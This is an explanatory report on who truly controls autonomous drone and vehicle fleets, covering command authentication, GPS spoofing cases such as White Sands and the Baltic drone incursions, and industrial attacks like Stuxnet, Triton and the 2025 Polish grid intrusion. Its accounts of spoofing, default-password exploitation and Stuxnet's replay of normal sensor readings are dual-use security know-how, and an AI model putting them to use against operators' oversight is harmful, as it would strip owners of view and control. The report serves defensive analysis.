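# Verifying who controls a fleet of autonomous systems

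## What does it mean to control an autonomous fleet?

An autonomous fleet is a group of drones, cars, boats or other machines that work under common direction and make some of their own decisions on board. Robotaxi companies run such fleets on city streets. Some police and fire services keep drones in weatherproof rooftop pods and have them take off by themselves when a call comes in, as Sheh, Geappen and Harriss describe in *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems*. Armies work on a larger scale. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of around 400 types, though human pilots still steer most of them. The Pentagon is setting up a command for autonomous warfare, as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up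 Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

Sheh and colleagues distinguish autonomous machines from automated ones. An automated machine follows predefined instructions and departs from them only in simple ways, such as stopping at an obstacle. An autonomous machine makes decisions based on its own sensing and computation.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential order on AI in national security, defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". This definition doesn't specify who has that ability, so a thief with a stolen control station (the equipment from which an operator sends orders and receives reports) would meet it. A fleet's owner also needs to know whether the people who can direct the machines have the right to do so.

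### Principals and operators

The principal is the person or body on whose behalf a fleet acts and whose orders it should follow, such as a city, a ministry or a delivery company. A principal is legitimate if the law, or whatever rules govern the fleet, gives it the right to command the fleet. The operator is the person or unit that directs the vehicles day to day under the principal's authority. A loyal and competent operator can still serve a principal with no right to command the fleet, for instance after a coup or a disputed sale of the company.

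Other texts use these words differently. In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), a drone "operator" is any legal or natural person operating, or intending to operate, one or more unmanned aircraft systems. *What are the applicability dates under EU regulation 2019/947 and 2019/945?*, a guidance page from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), explains that when a pilot works for a drone company, the company is the operator and the pilot is the "remote pilot". The European operator is therefore close to the principal in this report.

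Whether control of a fleet is legitimate depends on facts outside the machines. Under the Pentagon's definition, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), command and control belongs to "a properly designated commander". The Congressional Research Service separates who commands forces, a matter of authority, from how they do it, a matter of hardware and systems. Under the White House definition of a chain of command, a "properly designated succession of individuals" must also be working towards "a lawful objective". A vehicle can't directly check the designation or the lawfulness. It can check that a message matches a key, but people must have made sure beforehand that the right person holds that key.

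The arithmetic here uses an invented fleet of 1,024 identical vehicles owned by a public agency, the principal. One operator, a unit of the agency's staff, directs them from three control stations, each of which can reach every vehicle. One manufacturer built all the vehicles and supplies their software. The agency could not staff this fleet the way today's drone units are staffed. CSIS counts three to six people for a single small strike drone in Ukraine or Russia, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander. At that rate, using all 1,024 vehicles at once would take 3,072 to 6,144 people. The operator instead gives tasks to software that divides them among the vehicles, and no person looks at most of the resulting orders.

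### Ability and entitlement

People can command a vehicle if they can make it carry out an instruction they choose. Stopping it is much easier. Jamming, which drowns a radio signal in noise, can bring down a drone that depends on a constant link, but the jammer cannot send that drone anywhere. Similarly, a company can stop vehicles by switching off an online service they need, but this does not let it direct them. The White House memorandum addresses both dangers by requiring agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

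An attacker can mislead a vehicle without taking command of it. Spoofing replaces a signal with a false one that the receiver accepts. A drone that receives a false satellite signal still follows its operator's order to fly to a certain point, but arrives somewhere else. The control station may show nothing wrong, because the drone uses the same false signal to report its position. Senator Ruben Gallego lists termination and robustness to manipulation as separate requirements in his summary of the US directive on autonomous weapons, which appears in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A weapon could well meet one of these requirements but not the other.

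Someone can have the right to command a fleet without the technical power to do so. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises rules, adopted in April 2026, that let local emergency officials close an area to autonomous vehicles. The officials cannot move the cars themselves, so the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. These emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Conversely, a thief with the operator's keys can command the fleet without having the right to.

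### Five routes of control

A route of control is any channel through which someone can change a vehicle's behaviour. The obvious one is an order, as when an operator at a control station presses a button to make a drone climb, turn or fly back.

Software updates are less visible and reach further. A drone contains several small computers that run the motors, battery, radios and main flight program. Sheh and colleagues note that an organisation's ordinary IT department usually cannot manage them. If the manufacturer of the invented fleet updates the software overnight, all 1,024 vehicles may take a different path the next morning when the operator gives the same order to return to base.

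A vehicle accepts orders only from people whose keys are on its stored list. When a member of the operator's staff leaves, the agency deletes that person's key. Intruders who add their own key to the list do not need to break any code afterwards, because the vehicle will treat their orders as genuine.

Someone can change a vehicle's behaviour without touching it by altering the signals it uses to navigate and sense its surroundings. Sheh and colleagues recount how, in 2020, an artist slowly pulled a wagon of 99 phones across a bridge, and Google Maps reported a traffic jam there. Any self-driving vehicle that planned its route from that data would have gone another way. Small stickers on a road sign can have a similar effect, because a recognition program may mistake the altered sign for a different one when a human driver would not.

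The last route is the onboard decision model, the learned program that turns sensor data into action. Retraining changes this model, whereas the stickers only exploit its existing errors. A company might retrain its model after the vehicles fail to see a certain object on the road. Sheh and colleagues warn that if the model is opaque, nobody may be able to tell how fully the retraining has fixed the fault, or whether it has caused new errors elsewhere. The problem is worse in a fleet because every vehicle has, in effect, the same driver. A bad human driver can be dealt with by taking away one licence, but the equivalent here is to ground all 1,024 vehicles, which Sheh and colleagues do not consider workable.

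Some routes to control are more powerful than others. A software update can replace the list of accepted keys, the decision model and the program that interprets orders. An agency that guards its control stations closely but leaves updates to the manufacturer has therefore protected the less powerful route.

### The tools for checking messages and machines

A hash function turns a file or message of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single bit of the input produces a completely different string, according to the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If the manufacturer publishes the hash of a software release, the agency can compute the hash of the copy it received and compare the two. The comparison reveals alterations made in transit, but it doesn't protect against a release that was bad from the start or an attacker who can also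 replace the published hash.

A shared-key message code adds a secret to a checksum. The sender computes the checksum from the message and a key that the receiver also holds, and the receiver repeats the computation to see whether the results agree. NIST's *message authentication code (MAC)* entry, which uses the technical name for these codes, describes them as a means of detecting both accidental and intentional changes. But anyone who can check a code can also make one, so if all 1,024 vehicles held one key, a person who extracted it from a single captured vehicle could forge orders to the other 1,023.

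Digital signatures avoid this by using a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. Capturing a vehicle therefore doesn't let anyone forge orders. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, the method provides evidence of origin, evidence that nobody has altered the message, and "non-repudiation", meaning that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed. An eavesdropper can still read a signed order unless the sender also encrypts it. A signature also doesn't show whether an officer signed willingly or was forced to.

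The receiving vehicle still needs a way to confirm whose public key it holds. According to the glossary of OWASP, a software security organisation, a certificate binds information about a person or other entity to a public key, generally through the digital signature of a trusted third party. That third party is a certification authority, and the vehicle can use the certificate only if it already has the authority's own public key.

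Authentication establishes where a request came from, and authorisation establishes whether that source may make it. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) reduces the two to the questions "Who said this?" and "Who is trusted to access this?" A genuine order from one of the three control stations to enter closed airspace should pass authentication but fail authorisation.

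Lampson and colleagues also point out that no person addresses a computer directly. The computer receives keystrokes, network messages or signatures, each over some channel, and it needs a rule that ties the channel to a person. They call this tie "speaks for". A speaks for B if a statement from A is good reason to act as though B had made it. In the invented fleet, a key speaks for a control station, the station for the operator, and the operator for the agency. Cryptography can test whether a message came from the key. The links above the key are facts about custody, employment and law, which people have to record correctly and keep up to date.

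Every chain of checks depends on a root of trust, which is hardware or code that is trusted without being checked itself. One example is a small chip that holds the vehicle's private key and examines the first program to start. NIST's *roots of trust* entry describes such components as "inherently trusted" and concludes that they must be secure by design.

A tamper-evident log uses hashes to make later changes or deletions detectable. Each entry contains the hash of the one before. If someone alters entry 200, its hash no longer matches the value in entry 201, so hiding the change requires rewriting every later entry. Anyone who kept a separate copy of a later hash can detect the rewrite. The method protects entries only after they are written, so it does not detect entries that were false to begin with.

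### Why every check is out of date

Suppose the agency wants to confirm at noon that all 1,024 vehicles still answer to it. If one control station questions them in turn and each exchange takes a tenth of a second, the round takes 102 seconds, and the first answer is that old by the time the last arrives. Three stations sharing the work would need about 34 seconds. Better equipment can shorten this delay but not eliminate it. An intruder who takes over a vehicle just after it has answered goes unnoticed until the next round. Gaps in contact add to the problem. If each vehicle were reachable 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about ten would be silent at any moment, and the chance of finding the whole fleet in contact would be roughly 1 in 29,000.

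Stored information about keys can also become outdated. A computer that has established that orders signed with a certain key come from the operator usually stores that fact to avoid looking it up again. If a thief then copies the key, the stored fact is wrong. Lampson and colleagues considered notifying every machine that might hold the fact, but this fails when a machine is out of reach, so they gave each stored fact an expiry time instead. A short lifetime limits the harm but requires frequent refreshing from a source that is both highly secure and highly available, which they found very hard to build. With a lifetime of one hour, machines may accept a thief's orders for up to an hour.

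Most of a control station's information about a vehicle comes from telemetry, the vehicle's own reports of its position, condition and actions. An intruder who controls the vehicle's software can make those reports look normal. Attestation, in which a device sends signed evidence about the software it has loaded, reduces the problem to trusting a smaller component but doesn't eliminate it. NIST's *Roots of Trust* project page warns that a flaw in any component beneath a security mechanism could compromise that mechanism. The bottom layer is called a root of trust. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that sets standards for security chips, says in a definition quoted by the chip company PUFsecurity that people have to trust this component "because its misbehavior cannot be detected".

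Watching a vehicle from outside only partly solves the problem, and it works less well when the vehicle learns. If its behaviour changes as it learns and nobody can explain its decisions, the operator has no reliable picture of normal behaviour to compare it with. Sheh and colleagues add that people get used to odd behaviour, so an attacker inside the organisation can deflect questions by blaming the AI.

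### Autonomy and the radio link

CSIS calls the radio link to a human operator the "tether" and regards it as the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. Jamming, terrain, distance or the curvature of the Earth can cut the link, and most vehicles then crash or drift off course. Vehicles are becoming less dependent on the link as they become more autonomous. The operator of a more autonomous vehicle sets a goal, and the vehicle plans its route and finds its way without satellite navigation. CSIS says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that manages everything from end to end and that Russia's V2U comes closest, though it also describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems".

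Operators send corrections over a link that a jammer can cut. If a vehicle on a six-hour task makes contact every ten minutes, the operator has 35 chances to recall it between departure and return, and a recall never waits more than ten minutes. With hourly contact, the operator has only five chances. If the vehicle makes no contact, the operator can't recall it, and it will carry out even a mistaken or forged order to the end. Under the US directive, as CSIS quotes it, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". If such a weapon is out of contact, people may be unable to make any further decisions about it after activating it.

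Autonomy can weaken supervision even while the link works. Sheh and colleagues give the example of a drone that automatically compensates for wind. To its pilot, the drone seems to be flying slowly through still air, but it may be close to its mechanical limits as it flies into a headwind. If the compensation then fails, the pilot has much less time to react than the pilot of a simpler machine, who would have noticed the wind all along.

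European regulators respond by asking for more checks before the flight. EASA defines an automatic drone as one that follows a route its operator set in advance, with a remote pilot ready to take over if something unforeseen happens. An autonomous drone has to handle such events without the pilot. EASA therefore excludes autonomous drones from the "open" category of flights, because they need more verification than that category's procedures provide. Likewise, as the vehicles in the invented fleet make more decisions alone, their behavior would depend more on the software and models the manufacturer installed before departure and less on what the three control stations transmit afterwards.

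## How have drones been taken from their operators?

In some of the incidents that newspapers call drone hijackings, outsiders watched the drone's video. In others, they falsified or jammed the satellite signals it used to navigate, or were accused of doing so. Most of these incidents did not involve anyone sending the drone an order. Documented cases of an outsider taking over a drone's commands are rare, and the clearest come from researchers and from equipment that companies sell for that purpose.

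### Intercepted video

In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that Iranian-backed militants in Iraq had been recording live video from American Predator drones. US forces had found the recordings on captured laptops. The Predator transmitted its video without encryption, so cheap commercial software was enough to view it. US officials confirmed the interception but said they had no evidence that the militants had interfered with any flight. Watching the video a drone sends down gives no control over the commands sent up to it, but the militants could still learn whom a drone was following. Wired reported in October 2012 that more than half of the Predator and Reaper fleet still sent unencrypted video.

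A claim from June 2026 is much harder to assess. Handala, an Iran-linked hacker group, said it had had access "for months" to images from FBI drones. The FBI was using drones around World Cup stadiums at the time. The group published photos and footage as proof, according to AFP's *Iran-linked group claims hack of FBI drones*. The SITE Intelligence Group, which monitors jihadist groups, disputed the material. It found that a software platform had produced one of the videos in December 2024 to promote a US police department's surveys of tornado damage.

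SITE's finding discredits the video but does not rule out a breach, since hackers with real access could also have added borrowed footage to their evidence. Even authentic FBI footage would not show that anyone could steer a drone, because the group might have copied it from a server. The FBI holds the records that could settle the matter, and it has reasons to keep them private whether or not the breach happened.

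### Iran's capture of an RQ-170

In December 2011 Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170, a stealthy American surveillance drone. President Obama asked for it back, so nobody disputes that Iran had it, but accounts differ on how it came down. Iranian officials first said they had shot it down, then said they had used an electronic attack. An unnamed Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that specialists had cut the drone's radio link and then fed it false positions, so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its home base. US officials blamed a malfunction.

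Neither government has published flight data that would decide between these accounts. The aircraft's good condition fits a guided landing, but it could also fit a drone that lost its link and glided down. US military receivers can use encrypted satellite signals that an outsider cannot easily imitate, so the engineer's account can be right only if the drone was relying on unencrypted signals, at least after the jamming began. His account does not involve anyone forging an order to the drone.

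### The White Sands test

Iran's claim partly motivated an experiment at the University of Texas, according to Rees (2012), *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests*. The US Department of Homeland Security had offered researchers a chance to test ideas about weaknesses in civil GPS at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Todd Humphreys and his team proposed to take control of a civilian drone. The department agreed on condition that they supply the staff and all the equipment, including the target drone, according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs*.

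The team chose a Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter drone used in law enforcement. Its navigation system was built around an extended Kalman filter, a program that combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of position and motion, weighting each by its expected accuracy. On 19 June 2012, the researchers transmitted false GPS signals from about half a mile away while the drone hovered and forced it down despite its other sensors, according to their account in GPS World, *Drone Hack*. *Evaluation of Smart Grid and Civilian UAV Vulnerability to GPS Spoofing Attacks* reports that in the same series of tests, the team also gained precise control over the clock of a type of GPS receiver used in electricity grids.

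This is the best documented of the early cases, and the only dispute is over how far the result generalizes. Rees described the drone as unprotected and the conditions as ideal. Adaptive Flight, the manufacturer, said that the team had switched off the drone's mode for flying without GPS. The drone was also hovering, and SecurityWeek reported that the team had yet to test a moving one. The team's full analysis, *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014), uses "control" for what is strictly control over the drone's position estimate.

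Spoofing has since occurred outside test ranges. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) mentions that it hampered US Customs and Border Protection drone missions near the Mexican border.

### Right order, wrong place

Suppose the agency that owns the invented fleet of 1,024 vehicles signs an order to fly to a point P. A vehicle checks the signature, finds it genuine and steers until its receiver shows P. If a false signal adds an error e to every position the receiver shows, the vehicle will actually be at P − e when it appears to have arrived. An error of three kilometres to the north therefore puts it three kilometres south of where the agency sent it. Height works the same way, so if the false signal makes the vehicle appear to climb, it descends to compensate.

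A longer key or a better signature would not have helped here, because the order was genuine and the vehicle executed it. A tamper-evident log would contain only a valid order and the vehicle's report that it had carried it out. Spoofing also scales in a way that stealing keys does not, because a single transmitter can mislead every vulnerable receiver within range without a key to any of the vehicles.

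### Ukrainian drones in Baltic airspace

In 2026 this problem reached NATO territory. Ukraine has been sending explosive drones against Russia's Baltic ports, which handle nearly 40 per cent of the country's oil and gas exports, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026). Some stray into Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania or Finland. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counted nine incidents in the three Baltic states in 2025 and at least 15 more by 21 May 2026. The strays are a small share of the hundreds of drones Ukraine has launched towards north-western Russia, as Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives* notes.

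In March, one drone crashed in Lithuania, another crashed in Latvia, and a third struck the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia. The most serious incident followed on 7 May, when three drones entered Latvia from Russia. One hit an oil storage site at Rēzekne, about 40 kilometres from the border, where responders found four damaged empty tanks and soon put out a fire. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* (2026) blamed Russian electronic warfare but also said that the ministry could not yet confirm the drones' origin. Three days later, Ukraine's foreign minister said investigations had proved that Russia diverted the drones deliberately. Latvia's defence minister and then its prime minister resigned.

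On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down a drone over southern Estonia. NATO told Reuters that its Baltic air mission had never before fired a missile in defence of the alliance. Ukraine apologised for an "unintended incident" without explaining what had happened, according to Newsday (2026). The next day Lithuanian lawmakers took shelter underground as a drone approached Vilnius. A French jet shot down another drone over Latvia on 8 June, according to *Russia Is Redirecting Ukrainian Drones Into NATO Airspace*, by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. The incursions continued into the autumn, and at least four more drones strayed into the Baltic states on the night before 11 November, according to Sytas and Golubkova (2026) in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*.

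#### Lithuania's count of transmitters

Lithuania says Russia uses false satellite signals to steer Ukrainian drones into NATO airspace (Livingstone, 2026, *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO*). Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, counts 36 spoofing antennae in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, up from three in early 2025. He put their range at 450 kilometres but did not say how it was measured (Reuters, 2026, *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says*). Moscow has regularly denied such accusations.

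Earlier figures fit the trend. Euronews (2025) reported more than ten interference sites in July 2025, and the Lithuanian Ministry of Transport and Communications' *Deputy Minister Danielė* (2025) counted at least five sources of interference in March 2025 and 31 by October. All of these numbers come from the same regulator, so they are not independent evidence. The evidence of the effects is broader, since pilots in Lithuania reported GPS disruption 1,022 times in June 2025, up from 46 in June 2024, and the UN's civil aviation body has condemned Russia for the interference.

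The Lithuanian figure probably describes the danger to airliners better than the danger to low-flying drones. Satellite navigation uses frequencies that travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a distant transmitter from a low aircraft. A common approximation gives the horizon in kilometres as 4.12 times the square root of the aircraft's height in metres. An airliner at 12,000 metres is in view of a ground transmitter up to about 450 kilometres away, but a drone at 200 metres only up to about 58 kilometres away. A tall mast adds some distance, and unusual weather can add more. A low-flying drone that strayed into eastern Latvia more likely came within range of a transmitter much closer to its route.

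#### Rival explanations

The drones were mostly Ukrainian, as Kyiv and the Baltic governments have confirmed in most cases. Nearly all Western officials believe that Russian interference threw them off course. It is much less certain that Russia aimed them at its neighbours. A spokesman for Ukraine's foreign ministry said that Kyiv had intelligence of deliberate diversion, but Reuters reported no details. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, calls claims of systematic takeover "likely exaggerated" and finds navigation errors from electronic disruption more plausible in most cases.

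A senior Swedish military source gave Reuters a different reason for the crossings. He said Ukraine deliberately flies its drones close to the Baltic border because Russia would hesitate to fire towards NATO territory. Ukraine denies this. If he is right, a navigation error of a few kilometres could carry a drone across the border without anyone in Russia intending it. Russia says the Baltic states let Ukraine attack through their airspace. On the day of the depot strike, its defence ministry said Ukraine had used Latvian airspace to attack St Petersburg, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Accuses Ukraine of Launching Drone Attacks From Latvian Airspace* (2026). The Baltic governments and Kyiv reject the charge.

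Another theory is that onboard AI picked the oil depot's tanks because they look like targets in Russia. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian army's centre for unmanned systems, suggested this and noted that the drones had struck the same point, according to European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026). That detail is doubtful, because the defence ministry reported debris at the depot while still searching for the second drone's crash site, and Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* places the second crash in a field. The resemblance could still explain a strike by one drone. Just Security considers it conceivable that jamming only deprived the drone of its position and that its own software then mistook the depot for a Russian one, in which case no person chose the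 target.

Investigators have been unable to settle much of this. Estonian prosecutors closed the Auvere case in October because the explosion had left too little of the drone to establish its origin, according to Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026). Finnish prosecutors had ended their own inquiries in September, STT's *Syyttäjä lopetti Suomeen keväällä pudonneiden droonien esitutkinnat* (2026) reported. Even an intact wreck can mislead, because a drone's make doesn't show who sent it. Lithuania warned in August that Russia might stage an attack with Ukrainian drones, according to Euronews' *Russia plotting 'false flag' using Ukrainian drones, Lithuania warns* (2026).

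### Taking over the orders

Some authorities openly take control of other people's drones. A 2018 US law lets the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security "seize or exercise control of" a drone that threatens certain protected sites. D-Fend Solutions, an Israeli company, sells equipment that it says can take over an intruding drone's radio link and land the machine at a chosen spot. In 2016, independent researchers Nils Rodday, Ricardo Schmidt and Aiko Pras reported taking control of a type of professional drone that police used.

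Such methods depend on the design of the particular radio link, and some common command protocols do not require authentication. There is little public evidence of hostile takeovers in the field. This may be partly because the owner stops receiving reports from the drone, much as if it had flown out of range.

### Making satellite signals harder to fake

For decades, civil satellite navigation signals were open broadcasts with no proof of origin. The European Union's Galileo system has offered such proof since July 2025 through an operational service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication. Because Galileo broadcasts to everyone, an ordinary shared-key message authentication code would require giving every receiver the key, and any of them could then forge the signal.

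To get round this, the designers had each satellite send its navigation data with a code computed from a secret key, then release the key around half a minute later. The receiver stores the data and the code, then uses the released key to recompute the code and check that it matches. It also checks that the key belongs to a chain whose starting point is digitally signed. By the time a forger learns the key, receivers no longer accept new messages made with it.

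This protects the content of a satellite's signal but not its arrival time, which a receiver uses to work out its position. If someone records a genuine signal and rebroadcasts it a millionth of a second late, the code is still correct but the measured distance is 300 metres too long, because radio waves travel that far in that time. The receiver also needs a roughly correct clock of its own to tell whether a key was still secret when a message arrived. Attackers also target clocks. bb.lv's *Experts explained how Russia redirects Ukrainian drones towards the Baltic states* (2026) quotes an expert who describes false signals that make a drone's system behave as though ten years had passed, after which it may restart or lose control in flight.

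The American counterpart, Chimera, would also authenticate the ranging code, the part of the signal that receivers use to measure distance. Chimera is not a regular GPS service, but it was among the experiments planned for NTS-3, a test satellite that the US military launched in August 2025. Military signals such as the American M-code encrypt the ranging code, so a forger without the key cannot generate a convincing copy. But every receiver needs a secret key, and an enemy can capture receivers from drones lost over its territory. Most civilian fleets cannot get such equipment. None of these schemes stops jamming, because satellite signals are very faint when they reach the ground.

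A vehicle can also compare its satellite position with readings from other sensors. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and need no outside signal, but their errors build up. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. The comparison can therefore catch a sudden jump in the satellite position more easily than a slow drift. Programs that learn to recognise spoofing might do better, but *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* reports that they lack realistic training data, need too much computing power for small onboard computers and are hard to validate in real flight. It recommends research on lighter cryptographic checks for consumer drones and on swarms whose members compare their observations.

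Ukraine is trying to do without satellite navigation. Some of its short-range drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, but a cable is impractical for a flight to a Baltic port. For longer routes, its engineers are working on AI that navigates without a satellite signal. Satellite spoofing cannot mislead such a drone, but the operator has to rely on its onboard model to identify places correctly, which may be what failed at Rēzekne.

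## What have attacks on industrial control systems shown about lost control?

There is little public evidence of hostile drone takeovers, but investigators have published detailed accounts of attacks on power grids and factories. Grids and factories depend on industrial controllers, small rugged computers that open valves, run motors and switch circuits. Like a fleet operator, a utility may run dozens of similar unstaffed sites with the same software and often the same passwords, and its staff know what the machines are doing mainly from readings on a screen. Dragos, which sells security for industrial equipment, warns in *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* (2026) that standardised sites let an attacker reuse at one site what worked at another.

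An operator suffers a loss of view when true reports stop arriving, and a loss of control when the machines stop carrying out the operator's orders. Under hostile control, the machines carry out an intruder's orders instead. During a loss of view, the screen may go blank or show false reports. A blank screen is less dangerous because the operator knows something is wrong.

### Stuxnet and the normal readings

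Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, was a malicious program built to damage the centrifuges Iran uses to enrich uranium at Natanz. According to *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), it was meant to reprogram industrial controllers and hide the changes from the people running the equipment. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) showed that the code contained two quite different attacks, which hid themselves in different ways.

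The earlier attack raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, and one stage of it could last two hours. The program first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop to the control room and the automatic alarms. The plant's own control software kept running, but on false inputs, and its commands no longer had any effect. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis of this version, adds that the code also stopped operators from changing the valves during an attack. They would have been unable to see what was happening or control it.

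The later attack changed the speed of the centrifuges and suspended the normal control software for up to an hour. That software also refreshes the speed figures in the controller's memory, so any screen that displayed them would have kept showing the last normal value. Centrifuges normally spin at a constant speed, so a frozen figure would have looked right. Langner found that the attack did not also need to replay recorded readings, though many accounts say it did.

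Digital signatures on the readings would not have exposed either attack if the controller had signed them, because it would have signed the false numbers. The later version of Stuxnet abused signatures by carrying stolen digital certificates that made Windows computers accept it as legitimate software.

The better evidence came from outside the control system. Langner notes that staff in the hall could have heard the centrifuges slow almost to a stop and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. International inspectors also reported regularly on how many centrifuges were installed and running. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used the inspectors' data in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* to work out that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the peak number installed. Officials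 close to the inspectors put the usual failure rate at up to 10 per cent a year, so losing this many within a few months was unusual.

The inspectors' figures suggest that machines broke, but not why. Albright and colleagues call Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but also consider faulty manufacturing, and Langner notes that nobody has published how many controllers it infected. The code shows clearly how its makers meant to deceive the operators, but how often the deception worked and how much damage it hid remain uncertain.

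### Ukraine, 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut the power at three Ukrainian electricity distributors. The Center for Infrastructure Protection and Homeland Security (2016) describes this as the first publicly acknowledged power outage caused by a cyberattack. According to Packt's *Analysis of a real-world cyber-physical attack*, the intruders took over the screens staff used to run the network and put at least 27 substations out of service. About 225,000 customers lost power, a figure Packt takes from E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). Staff at one company later described watching the cursor move across the screen and open circuit breakers while their own mouse had no effect.

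This was hostile control, gained without having to forge a command. The substations received ordinary commands from the real control stations, so a check that each command came from an approved station would have passed every one, even though the people who were supposed to be using the stations were not the ones issuing the commands.

The intruders also made recovery harder by interfering with the telephone system's backup power supply and disabling the converters that carried commands to substation equipment. The companies responded by taking their control software offline, which ended the intruders' control but also left the companies unable to monitor most of the network. According to CyOTE (2025), a US Department of Energy programme that studies such attacks, the companies restored power within six hours because engineers drove to the substations and operated the equipment by hand.

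### Triton, 2017

In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant reached the safety controllers. These computers are separate from the ones that run production, and they shut the plant down when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. If an attacker disables them, nothing visibly changes on an ordinary day, but the plant has no protection when something goes wrong.

The controllers, made by Schneider Electric, had a physical key switch that cannot be turned remotely. In its normal running position, the switch blocks changes to the program, but staff had left it in the programming position. The intruders loaded their own code, later named Triton, but it caused a fault, and in August the controllers shut the plant down as designed. The security company FireEye made the case public that December. In 2022, US prosecutors published charges against an employee of a Russian government research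 institute. They alleged that the code was meant to make the safety system unsafe while it appeared to work normally, and that it had caused two emergency shutdowns. Staff had attributed the first, in June, to an equipment fault.

A physical switch is a strong safeguard because it does not depend on software that an intruder might already have altered. But somebody has to turn it for every legitimate change and then turn it back. Each update to the invented fleet would require 1,024 visits. If staff forgot to reset one switch in fifty, about 20 vehicles would remain open to changes, and the agency would need a way to identify them.

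### Poland's wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, and a manufacturing company. The fullest account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer emergency teams. The report compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

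Each farm feeds the grid through an unstaffed substation, where a controller sends readings to the regional grid company and carries out the company's orders. When the intruders ruined these controllers, the grid company could no longer monitor or control the farms, which kept generating power. CyberScoop's *After major Poland energy grid cyberattack, CISA issues warning to U.S. audience* quotes the American cybersecurity agency's summary that the operator could not control or monitor the sites as designed.

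CERT Polska thinks the intruders' access also put electricity generation at risk. Its analysis found that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if they had stopped all 30 farms, but the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* claims that the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity. That number closely matches the number of heating customers of the large plant, where the attack failed. Antivirus software there missed the destructive program, but a separate monitoring system detected changes to decoy files it had planted, raised the alarm and halted the damage on more than 100 computers.

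#### How the intruders got in

Every farm had a gateway for remote access that anyone on the internet could reach. It accepted a password without a second factor, such as a code from a phone. CERT Polska notes that companies in this industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password might have opened many of them. Some gateways had also had known security flaws, sometimes for long periods. CERT Polska could not establish which weakness was used at each site, because the intruders reset the gateways and erased most of the evidence.

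Much of the equipment behind the gateways still had its default passwords. SecurityWeek's *Default ICS Credentials Exploited in Destructive Attack on Polish Energy Facilities* says that the gateways did too, but CERT Polska reports default passwords only on the equipment behind them. Most of the farms used Hitachi controllers. The intruders logged in with a default account and installed corrupted firmware, the low-level software that runs a device's hardware. The controllers then restarted endlessly.

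Hitachi had already added a defence against this to its newer firmware, which could check an update's digital signature before installing it. Customers had to switch the check on, however, and none of those who had it had done so. The intruders found four firmware versions at the farms, and only one was recent enough to include the check. That version also had a known flaw that let an attacker bypass the check, and Hitachi fixed the flaw in a later release. An owner whose equipment list recorded only whether a controller supported signed firmware would therefore have wrongly thought it was protected, because it also needed the right setting and the later update.

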